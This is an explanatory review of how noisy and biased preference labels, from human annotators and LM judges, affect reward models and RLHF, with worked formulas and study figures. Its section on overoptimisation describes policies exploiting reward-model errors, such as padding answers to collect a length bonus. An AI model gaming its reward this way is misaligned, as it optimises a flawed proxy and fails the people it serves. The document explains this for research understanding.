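# Noisy and noiseless preference labels in reward learning for language models: when results from human preferences hold for model-generated ones

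## Preference labels, reward models and the two kinds of labelling error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its answers. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good answer but people can tell which of two answers they prefer. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

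A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt was judged better. The label comes from a preference source, which can be a person, a group of annotators, a reward model, or an LM judge (a language model prompted or trained to compare answers). LM judges have spread in large part because their labels are cheaper. Lambert puts the cost of a human label at a dollar or more and that of a model's label at under a cent. But people and models make different mistakes, so a result established with one kind of label may not hold for the other.

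### From a label to a policy

Suppose the prompt "Why does bread rise?" has two answers. Answer A gives two correct sentences about yeast and carbon dioxide. Answer B runs to four paragraphs, repeats itself and gets a fact wrong. A preference source compares them, and the label marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The judgement is relative, so the chosen answer may also be wrong, as Lambert points out, but less so than the rejected one.

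A reward model turns many such labels into a score. It is usually a language model with a small extra output layer, which produces one number r for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the scores to the labels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a reward advantage of 0.85 gives about 70 per cent, and an advantage of 3 gives 95 per cent. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought this model into deep reinforcement learning by asking people to compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games.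 They likened the reward to an Elo rating in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

To fit the reward model, developers minimise a logistic loss, summed over the labels:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores A 0.85 higher than B. A label favouring A then adds about 0.36 to the loss, and a label favouring B adds about 1.2. If 70 of 100 annotators choose A, the average loss on this pair is lowest when the model gives A a 0.7 probability of being preferred, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.85. Inconsistent labels are therefore useful in this model, because the split between annotators indicates how large the gap is.

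The language model being optimised is called the policy. Best-of-n draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy's weights. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the weights. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring answers more probable, in steps small enough to keep each new policy close to the previous one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It replaces the reward in the logistic loss with β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), where π(y) is the probability of answer y under the policy, π_ref(y) is its probability under the starting model, and β is a constant. Training then raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, so a wrong label affects the policy directly.

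All three move the policy away from its starting point, and researchers usually measure how far with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 nats for the best of 16 answers and about 6 for the best of 1,000. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to discourage the policy from moving far from the starting model. Lambert reports that many recipes for training reasoning models have dropped this penalty, partly because their rewards are harder to exploit.

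The KL penalty is used because a reward model only approximates what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is optimised too far against such a model. In their simulation, the scores of a fixed "gold" reward model with six billion parameters counted as the truth, and they trained other, mostly much smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised the policy against one of these, the gold score first rose and then fell while the learned reward kept rising, which is called overoptimisation. A KL penalty did not help much in their runs. It had a similar effect to stopping the training early and gave no better gold score at the same KL distance from the initial policy, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

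In overoptimisation, as Lambert explains, the policy gets better at raising the reward, but the reward was never quite the right target. This differs from overfitting, where a model does badly on new examples of the same task. If the reward model for the bread question has learned even a small bonus for length, the policy can raise its reward by writing answers longer than any the annotators saw. This is an exploitable error, meaning a systematic error in favour of bad answers that the policy can learn to produce.

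### Random and systematic error

Now suppose that A, the short correct answer, really is better, and that 70 per cent of a large pool of annotators prefer it. In a random sample of 25 annotators from this pool, the majority will choose A about 98 per cent of the time. An LM judge that always picks the longer answer will choose B every time it labels the pair. The annotators' error is random, so it averages out over many labels. The judge's error is systematic: it recurs for every answer with the same property, in this case greater length, so repeating the labelling does not remove it.

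Accuracy alone does not distinguish the two kinds of error. If the longer answer is better on 70 per cent of prompts, a judge that always picks it is right 70 per cent of the time. Its flip rate (the share of labels reversed relative to a stated reference) is then 30 per cent, the same as the annotators' on the bread question.

Whether a labelling error is bias or noise also depends on who does the labelling and how many annotators there are. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, worked out the conditions under which the Bradley-Terry model describes human labels. In their account, each annotator adds a personal bias to the true value of each answer and always picks the answer with the higher total. The only randomness is in which annotator is drawn. If the difference between a person's biases towards the two answers follows a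 standard logistic distribution across the population, the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly. Individual biases therefore act as noise across many annotators, provided that the biases are independent. On this account, a single LM judge that labels a whole dataset is one annotator drawn once, so no other annotators' biases offset its own.

Crowds of annotators can also violate the independence condition. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotators with the same working conditions and prior exposure may be biased in the same direction on the same prompts. Hiring more of them would then reproduce the bias. Lambert cites work that found LM judges to be inconsistent evaluators that also favour their own answers.

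### Two meanings of "noiseless"

Researchers use "noiseless" to mean either that labels are repeatable or that they are correct. In many simulations, the labels are both. Gao and colleagues always marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, so their labels were repeatable, and they were correct because the gold score defined which answer was better. Christiano and colleagues used the same kind of synthetic oracle in some of their experiments.

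*B-Pref*, a benchmark by Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), includes a simulated teacher whose preference labels are consistent but sometimes wrong. Its teachers compare stretches of behaviour by simulated robots. The oracle teacher adds up the true reward over each stretch and picks the higher total. The myopic teacher also gives a pair the same label every time, but it labels some pairs wrongly because it discounts each earlier moment by a further factor of 0.9, so the end of a stretch counts for more than the beginning.

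*ABC-Align* (2026) compares the two kinds of source in a simulation where the true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features. The simulated annotator labels pairs using the true difference in reward plus random noise, while the biased teacher uses slightly wrong weights and no noise. A parameter μ sets how far the weights are off. Because the features follow a symmetric normal distribution, the share of pairs that the teacher mislabels equals the angle between the right and wrong weight vectors divided by 180 degrees. At 18 degrees, the teacher mislabels a tenth of all pairs, and it would mislabel the same pairs if it labelled the dataset again.

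When comparing people with models, it is more useful to define "noiseless" as repeatable. A source's labels are noiseless in this sense if it gives the same pair the same label every time, even if that label is wrong.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) counts a model's labels as biased whenever its probability of preferring an answer differs from the human probability. By that definition, even a judge that always picks A, the better answer, on the bread question is biased, because its probability of preferring A is 1 and the annotators' is 0.7. Its labels don't show how often annotators prefer A.

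### Four patterns of error

A flip rate leaves open which labels are wrong, and in which direction. Four patterns cover most of what researchers simulate or suspect.

With uniform flips, every label is equally likely to be reversed, whatever the pair. Lee and colleagues use a "mistake" teacher that reverses 10 per cent of otherwise perfect labels, and *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) calls data of this type ε-mislabelled. Christiano and colleagues built a version of this noise into their reward model by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the annotator answers at random. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when one clip is far better than the other. Half of random answers are right by chance, so the assumed error rate never falls below 5 per cent.

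Margin-dependent flips are labelling errors that become more likely as the two answers get closer in quality. The Bradley-Terry model produces errors of this kind. Sun and colleagues write the chance of a correct label as σ(β × gap), where the gap is the true difference in reward and β is the annotator's ability (a different β from the one in DPO). At β = 0 the labels are random, and as β goes to infinity they become perfect. Accuracy also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. If both answers come from one model and their quality is normally distributed with variance 1, an annotator with β = 1 labels about 67 per cent of pairs correctly. With a variance of 10, the same annotator labels 84 per cent correctly. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* treats ambiguous comparisons as a separate case, called ω-uncertain data.

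The difference between uniform and margin-dependent flips is easiest to see when one answer is much better than the other. If answer A is paired with a string of gibberish, the mistake teacher still labels the gibberish as better one time in ten, while an annotator whose errors depend only on the margin almost never does.

The flip rate can also depend on the prompt or the answer even where the quality gap stays the same. A question about tax law may get more flipped labels than one about bread because it is harder to check. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) calls this instance-dependent noise and considers it typical of preference data, in which complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. An average flip rate for a whole dataset therefore hides regions where the labels are nearly useless. The flips can still go in either direction, so repeated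 labelling by independent annotators helps as long as they are right more often than wrong.

Errors tied to a property such as length are directional. One can model the judge that favours length as comparing r(A) + c × length(A) with r(B) + c × length(B), for some positive constant c. It reverses a label only when the worse answer is longer by enough that the length bonus exceeds the gap in quality. These errors are predictable from the text, so a reward model fits them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* predicts that reward models will absorb directional errors for this reason, and that policy optimisation will make them more visible.

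A reward model that favors long answers was not necessarily trained on labels that favor them. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly swapped half the labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences, so that they held no information about quality. The correlation between reward and answer length was 0.39 with the swapped labels, compared with 0.16 with the original ones.

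Real sources presumably mix all four patterns. Lee and colleagues changed one thing about their oracle at a time to isolate the effect of each change, and they acknowledge that perhaps none of the resulting teachers matches a real person.

### Disagreement that is not error

The discussion so far has assumed that one answer is better, but often neither is. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and invites readers to say which poem is better, which no fact can settle. If annotators split 70 to 30 over the poems, the minority may simply like a different sort of poem. Asking the same annotators again partly tests this, because careless annotators will change their answers while those with settled tastes will repeat them. But annotators with a settled bias will also repeat their answers, so a researcher can't tell a bias from a value using the labels alone.

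A flip rate has to be measured against a reference, such as a majority vote, an expert or a gold reward model, and the choice of reference determines which labels count as mistakes. If the reference is the annotators' own majority vote, every minority preference counts as noise. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) describes human evaluation as unbiased but noisy in small samples, and model evaluation as biased. This is true by construction, because human preference is what the paper sets out to estimate. If the aim is factual accuracy and people also favour long, confident answers, human labels are biased too.

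Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic preference data is "low-noise and high-bias". This is a practitioner's summary rather than a measurement, and shared leanings among annotators are one reason to doubt that human data is low-bias. But it shows why results from one source may not hold for the other. Taking the majority of five labels per pair works well when annotators are independent, but it helps little when a judge picks the longer answer all five times. A finding from one preference source holds for another only if both sources share the error patterns it depends on.

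## How often human annotators and LM judges disagree with others and with themselves

Two people comparing the same answers usually agree, but disagree often enough that a single label is weak evidence of which answer is better. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites agreement rates of 76 per cent from an early summarisation project and 73 per cent from an early instruction-following project. Later rates are similar. For *TaP* (2025), three PhD students labelled 300 pairs of answers in Chinese and agreed almost 80 per cent of the time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 labelled each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4 per cent of the time on average, and all three agreed on 57.8 per cent of pairs.

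These percentages depend on how many options the annotators have. People guessing at random agree half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The experts' labels for the research reports have a kappa of 0.43. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels and were unanimous on 39 per cent of samples, which implies 57 per cent agreement between any two of them. If random guesses would be spread evenly over the four labels, kappa is about 0.42, almost the same as for the research reports.

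The subject makes more difference. Kappa on the research reports was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), people picked the better of two research proposals, and their agreement was only 0.24 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic. Incompetence is unlikely to explain all of this disagreement. The 16 annotators in *HREF* (2024) had each labelled at least 9 of 10 easy pairs correctly in a qualifying test, but they agreed with one another only 60 to 74 per cent of the time, depending on the type of task. They could also call a tie, which gave them more ways to disagree.

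Agreement also falls when the answers are close in quality. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) finds much higher agreement over three clearly different systems than over six systems, several of which are similar. Margin-dependent noise would produce this pattern. An agreement rate therefore depends on which pairs are compared as well as on who judges them.

Instructions can also change how often annotators disagree. For *LMUnit* (2024), 15 annotators judged answers to 20 queries. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.04 when they said which answer they preferred and 0.52 when they checked each answer against specific criteria. Some of that gain may come from asking a narrower question, since two people can agree that an answer is faithful to its source documents and still disagree about which answer they prefer.

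### From agreement to an error rate

Suppose that one answer in every pair really is better, that each annotator picks it with probability p, and that annotators make their mistakes independently. Two annotators then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 73 per cent gives p ≈ 0.84, so each annotator is wrong about 16 per cent of the time. The error rate is about 14 per cent for 76 per cent agreement, and about 17 per cent for the experts' 71.4 per cent agreement.

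*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the 71.4 per cent as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the experts' labels. Under the assumptions above, that bound is too low. A model that always picked the better answer would match a single expert's label about 83 per cent of the time. Two experts agree less often because either of them can make a mistake.

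The formula also assumes that every pair is equally hard. If annotators instead labelled 46 per cent of pairs perfectly and guessed on the other 54 per cent, they would still agree 73 per cent of the time, but their average error would be 27 per cent. As long as annotators never do worse than guessing, 73 per cent agreement is compatible with any average error from 16 to 27 per cent.

Independence is the weakest assumption. If annotators have an error rate e, and their errors have a correlation ρ, then

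disagreement = 2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ)

If the two labellers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the same 73 per cent agreement implies an error rate of about 26 per cent instead of 16. At a correlation of 1, the labellers always agree, whatever their error rate. For example, two copies of a judge that always picks the longer answer agree on every pair, including those they get wrong. An agreement rate therefore can't separate noise from bias, because it is lowered only by errors that the two labellers don't share.

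There may also be no right answer. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30 per cent of examples. The analysis attributed less than a quarter of those disagreements to pure annotation error. If 70 per cent of readers prefer one poem and 30 per cent prefer another, two randomly chosen readers will agree 58 per cent of the time without either making a mistake, but the formula would give a 30 per cent error rate.

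### Asking the same person twice

Asking the same person a question twice rules out differences of taste between people as a cause of disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared chatbot answers to their own past queries and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. The rate was 74 per cent where they had first called one answer much better and 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better. Margin-dependent noise would produce a difference in this direction, but with only 29 slight preferences it could be chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", and a switch to that option presumably counted as a change, so fewer than 32 per cent of the preferences may have reversed.

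The 68 per cent is no higher than the agreement between different people in most of the studies above. This suggests that much of the disagreement between annotators comes from individuals changing their minds, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. People seem more consistent when they describe answers than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and their ratings of overall similarity changed by a third of a point on average across 24 repeats.

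In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets of scores out of 100. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms they score how harmful a prompt is. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that the same person gave to similar items, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. They found such gaps in 20 per cent of cases in PRISM and 36 per cent in PluriHarms. One annotator scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

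The PluriHarms figure overstates how inconsistent the ratings are. It is based on seven pairs of prompts, but according to the paper, four of those pairs differ in a way that should change the score. On the three equivalent pairs, scores differed by more than 15 points in 29 per cent of cases.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of PluriHarms prompts. The less consistent half of the annotators also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency goes together with leniency, so it is not symmetric noise around a shared opinion. If so, averaging over more annotators of the same kind would not remove its effect.

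The link may be partly mechanical, because an annotator who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close majorities. The result doesn't show which majority was right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators improves a reward model. The result also concerns scores rather than preferences. An annotator who takes 13 points off every score still ranks any two items the same way, so this difference in leniency would disappear from preference labels.

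A retest also does not detect consistent biases. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative".

### Noise estimates for public datasets

Most public datasets contain no repeated judgements, so researchers estimate their noise indirectly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* uses Cleanlab, a program that compares labels with a model's predictions and flags likely errors. The shares of flagged samples differ enormously:

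| Dataset | Who labelled it | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and an LM | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | An LM | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Nobody verified that the flagged labels were wrong. A high share of flagged labels may mean only that the labels are hard to predict, perhaps because the two answers are similar. Shen and colleagues found that paired answers are much more alike in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback, so the annotators may not be responsible for the whole difference. The method also misses systematic errors, such as a judge's preference for length, because the model learns to predict them. Consistent labels would therefore produce a low share, like UltraFeedback's 6 per cent, whether or not they were correct.

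### Repeating and rewording the question for an LM judge

Verdicts from LM judges can change from one run to the next, with the order of the answers, with the wording of the prompt, and with the model used as the judge. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) argues that researchers should measure these four kinds of variation separately.

When an LM judge's verdict changes between runs, that is the closest equivalent of a person changing their mind. Such changes are least common at temperature 0, where the model picks its most probable next token. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier work in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95 per cent of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70 per cent at temperature 1.

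Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make an LM judge's labels fully repeatable. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same 50 pairs ten times at that setting. On average, two runs disagreed on 6.4 per cent of the pairs. All the disagreement came from ten pairs, on which two runs differed about a third of the time. A majority vote over several runs would make the verdicts on those ten more stable, but it wouldn't correct any errors on the other 40, which got the same verdict in every run.

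Rewording an LM judge's prompt can change its verdicts far more often than rerunning it does. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts under eight versions of the judging instructions, and ran each version twice. A version that asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions changed the outcome on 28.2 percentage points more of the prompts than rerunning the judge did. Another version, which told the judge to put accuracy first, changed outcomes on 6.7 points more of the prompts than rerunning did, but the overall score between the two models barely moved, so the changes must have largely cancelled out.

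Developers usually label a whole dataset with one prompt, so the effect of its wording recurs in every label, and rerunning the judge with the same prompt won't reveal it. An LM judge's labels are close to noiseless only when the prompt is fixed, but fixing the prompt also turns its influence into a bias.

### Position bias

Many LM judges favour an answer because of where it appears. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, asked three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model to compare pairs of summaries, then swapped the order and asked again. The largest model chose the same position both times on 18 per cent of pairs, the middle one on 21 per cent and the smallest on 56 per cent. In these cases the largest model nearly always chose the summary shown first, and the other two nearly always chose the one shown second.

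Newer judges vary widely in how strongly they favour one position. Norman and colleagues tested 21 models, including several from 2026, on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with human labels. They measured how far the share of wins for the answer in position A was from one half. The distance was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Order can still affect a judge whose distance is near zero, because it may favour the first answer on some pairs and the second on others. In *What Proves You Wrong*, the main judge was consistent across both orders on 950 of 1,200 pairs, so order mattered on about a fifth of them.

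Two of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10, so their verdicts were highly repeatable but depended partly on the order of the responses.

Position bias can add either random noise or systematic error to a reward model's training labels, depending on how developers order the answers. The reward model scores each answer alone, without information about its position. If the order is random, position bias favours each answer equally often, so its errors act like random label flips. If one system's answers always come first, the same bias becomes a systematic error in favour of that system. Lee, Phatale and colleagues averaged the judge's preferences over both orders. On pairs where position alone decides the preference, this gives a label near 50-50, which carries little information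 but favours neither answer.

Norman and colleagues found much less evidence of length bias. Under a single set of instructions, the correlation between the answers' difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But this correlation does not control for quality, so a judge could still overvalue length when the longer answer is worse.

### Preferences that go in a circle

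A judge's preferences are intransitive if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward model can reproduce such a cycle, because the reward r(A) would have to be higher than r(B), r(B) higher than r(C), and r(C) higher than r(A). If the three labels count equally, the Bradley-Terry model fits them best when all three answers have the same reward.

Random error alone produces cycles. If each of the three labels comparing three answers is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, a cycle appears with probability e(1 − e), or about 13 per cent of the time at an error rate of 16 per cent. To show that a judge's preferences are truly circular, one would have to find the same cycle in repeated runs. A judge can also be biased without producing cycles. If it adds a bonus for length to each answer's quality, it still ranks answers by a single number, so its preferences never form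 a cycle.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) has a judge score each answer separately, then checks whether the higher-scoring answer also wins the direct comparison. Conflicts were widespread. GPT-5-Chat was among the more consistent judges but still did poorly on the harder set of questions. A judge with circular preferences must contradict its own scores somewhere, because scores can't form a cycle, but a conflict can also arise without a cycle.

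### Whether different judges make the same mistakes

Using several judges removes their individual biases only if those biases differ. In *TaP*, LM judges agreed with each other more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with almost 80 per cent for people. If the judges' errors were independent and ties were rare, each judge's error rate would be about 5 per cent. But the judges would agree just as often if they made more errors and made them on the same pairs. They agreed with people between almost 80 and 90 per cent of the time, which is not enough to tell whether their errors were independent or shared.

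In *What Proves You Wrong*, a second judge from a different model family agreed with the main judge on 86 per cent of the comparisons where the order of the two options had not affected the main judge's choice. This figure also measures agreement, not the correlation between the judges' errors. Measuring that correlation requires a trusted reference, to count how often both judges are wrong on the same pair and compare that with the rate expected if their errors were independent.

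Human labels are an imperfect standard for assessing LM judges because they contain errors too. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4's labels matched human ones on 75 per cent of sampled pairs for helpfulness and 78 per cent for harmlessness. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, all of which matched between 79 and 85 per cent of the human labels on MT-Bench, excluding ties. The same judges ranged from 65 to 96 per cent on JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness. Noise in the human labels could explain why the MT-Bench range is narrower. If 16 per cent of the labels were wrong at random, a perfect judge would score 84 per cent.

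The direction of disagreements is more informative than their number. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, only one answer in each pair drew on the user's stored personal details. An LM judge and several reward models matched the users' choices only about 59 per cent of the time, and they chose the personalised answer considerably more often than the users did. Random error by the users would lower agreement but would not make the models favour personalised answers so much more than the users did.

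### Splitting the error into bias and variance

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, separate these errors explicitly. At least 50 people from a given group, such as women, said whether each of 120 online comments was toxic to them. The share who said yes counted as the truth. Other people and several LMs then estimated that share without seeing the answers. When one averages k such estimates, the expected squared error is

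error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Here μ is the average bias, V is the variance of a single estimate, and γ is the correlation between the estimates' remaining errors. Adding annotators shrinks only the last term.

A single estimate from a GPT model had less error than a single person's estimate, with a smaller bias and a much smaller variance. For women's judgements, the model's estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels. The bread question from the previous section shows how this can happen. If 70 per cent of people prefer answer A, the average of five people's votes has an expected squared error of 0.042. An LM that always misjudges the share by 20 points has a squared error of 0.04. The average of six or more people's votes is more accurate than the LM, and asking the LM again does not reduce its error.

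The LMs behaved much like this. Averaging repeated samples from one model helped little. Combining models from different families reduced the error modestly, but the mixture was often worse than the best single model. Amin and colleagues also found that after post-training, the stage that includes preference training, variance was about ten times lower but bias was generally higher. Letting models reason before answering sometimes increased the bias too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that judges became less consistent when they could not reason first. The tasks differ, but both results fit the idea that a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

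Amin and colleagues measured how well LMs estimate a group's average perception of toxicity, which is a different task from choosing the better of two answers. Their design also treats the average of people's labels as the truth, so those labels are unbiased by definition. And their LMs gave percentages, whereas an LM judge usually picks one answer. If a judge always picks A on the bread question, treating its choice as an estimate of the share of people who prefer A gives a squared error of 0.09, which is worse than averaging three people's votes.

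## What random and systematic errors do to a reward model in theory

Suppose an annotator prefers answer A to answer B with probability q, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts from their rewards, but a slip then reverses each label with probability ρ. A label favours A if the annotator preferred A and made no slip, or preferred B and did:

P(label favours A) = (1 − ρ)q + ρ(1 − q) = (1 − 2ρ)q + ρ

If ρ is 0.25, this becomes q/2 + 0.25, so every probability ends up between 0.25 and 0.75. A reward model trained on enough of these labels learns the new probabilities, and its reward gaps shrink to match:

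| True reward gap | P(A preferred) | P(label favours A) | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 10 | almost 1 | 0.75 | 1.10 |

No fitted reward gap can exceed log 3, about 1.10, because the Bradley-Terry model predicts a 75 per cent preference at that gap.

For any flip rate below one half, the label probability is above one half exactly when q is, so the better answer still gets the higher reward. But small reward gaps halve and large ones shrink by more, so an answer that is three times as far ahead looks only about twice as far ahead.

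Whether this matters depends on how developers use the reward. Best-of-n sampling depends only on how the reward ranks answers, so any increasing function of the true reward picks the same winner. Sun and colleagues therefore propose "order consistency" as the main goal of reward modelling. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the scale of the reward matters too. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so uniform flips, which shrink the differences between rewards, produce a policy closer to the starting model.

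The fitted gaps also no longer add up. If A is 1 better than B and B is 2 better than C, the fitted gaps are 0.47 and 0.80, which sum to 1.27. The direct comparison of A with C gives 0.98, so no set of scores fits all three. This mismatch can reverse the order of answers that nobody compared directly. Suppose answer D is 3 better than answer X and the two are compared directly, while answer E is 2.7 better than X but is linked to it only through a chain of three comparisons, each with a gap of 0.9. The model then scores D 0.98 above X and E 1.29 above X, so it ranks E above D although D is better.

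Bradley-Terry noise, in which errors become rarer as the reward gap grows, avoids this problem. If less able annotators prefer A with probability σ(gap/ω), where ω is above 1, the reward model learns every gap divided by ω, so the gaps keep their relative sizes.

If the flip rate is known, one can invert the formula to recover q. Several loss corrections build on this idea. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that some losses rank reward functions correctly at any flip rate below one half.

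### How many more labels random flips require

The order survives flips if there are enough labels, but flips raise the number needed. Suppose 55 per cent of annotators prefer A. A majority vote then needs about 270 labels to favour A with 95 per cent probability. If a quarter of the labels flip, the share favouring A drops to 52.5 per cent, and the vote needs about 1,080. The lead over one half shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ρ, and the number of labels grows with the inverse square of the lead:

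extra cost for close pairs ≈ 1 / (1 − 2ρ)²

This factor is 4 at a flip rate of 25 per cent and 25 at 40 per cent. It is about 2.2 at 16 per cent, the error rate implied by 73 per cent agreement between annotators under simple assumptions. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) derives the same factor for a policy that learns from comparisons without a reward model. Uniform flips at rate ρ multiply the policy's average update by 1 − 2ρ but leave each label's variance as large as before.

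Flips increase the number of labels needed by a larger factor for clear pairs than for close ones, though the total is still small. When the true reward gap is 3, a single label without flips favours the better answer 95 per cent of the time. When 25 per cent of labels are flipped, matching that takes a majority vote of 13 labels.

Sun and colleagues show that a small error in the estimated probability p produces an error 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in the reward gap. An error of one percentage point therefore shifts the gap by 0.04 when the answers are equally good and by about 0.22 when the true gap is 3. They conclude that annotators should compare answers that are fairly close in reward. But in the same paper they recommend comparing answers to different prompts, because the gaps are then larger on average and annotators make fewer mistakes. These recommendations conflict because close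 pairs are better for measuring the size of a gap, while distant pairs are better for getting the order right.

Im and Li's *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* gives a formal guarantee for DPO and several related methods. In their model, prompts fall into two clusters with opposite correct labels. Each prompt is a vector scattered around the centre of its cluster, and early in training the model separates the clusters along the line between the averages of the two labelled groups. Flips put some prompts in the wrong group, which brings the averages closer together by a factor of 1 − 2ρ. The sampling error from N labels does not shrink with them. As long as the remaining distance is large enough, the model ranks almost all new pairs correctly. The condition on the flip rate is

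ρ ≤ 1/2 − C × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N)

where γ measures how tightly the prompts cluster and C is a constant, equal to 1.5 in one of the proof's main lemmas. With that constant and γ = 1, a thousand labels tolerate a flip rate of up to 13 per cent, and ten thousand tolerate 36 per cent. With much looser clusters, at γ = 1/8, ten thousand labels are too few for the guarantee even without flips, while a hundred thousand tolerate 23 per cent. Nearly the same guarantee holds for margin-dependent noise.

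Im and Li checked the pattern by training Llama-3.1-8B on statements about two AI behaviours and flipping up to half the labels. Accuracy stayed high at higher flip rates for the behaviour whose positive and negative examples were further apart in the model's representations. This distance also depends on the model, so the same label noise in the same dataset can reduce accuracy more for one model than for another.

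The guarantee covers only new pairs from the same distribution as the training data, whereas a policy under optimisation writes answers unlike those the annotators saw. It also assumes that training is short enough for the loss to stay within a constant factor of its starting value, and that flips are independent of the content. The result cannot hold in general when each label has its own flip probability, although Im and Li expect it to, with the average probability replacing ρ. If most flips involve long answers, for example, the errors shift the averages in a consistent direction instead of cancelling.

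### Why more labels do not correct a bias

Suppose a judge favours length. On the bread question, the short answer A has a true advantage of 0.85 over B, but the judge adds 1.5 to B's score for its extra length. A's advantage falls to −0.65. If the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with these biased scores, the judge picks A only 34 per cent of the time.

With 11 labels from this judge, the majority favours the wrong answer 86 per cent of the time, and with 101 labels, more than 99.9 per cent. When the errors are random flips, adding labels makes the majority more accurate. If randomly flipping 25 per cent of labels reduces the annotators' support for A from 70 to 60 per cent, the majority is wrong 25 per cent of the time with 11 labels and about 2 per cent with 101.

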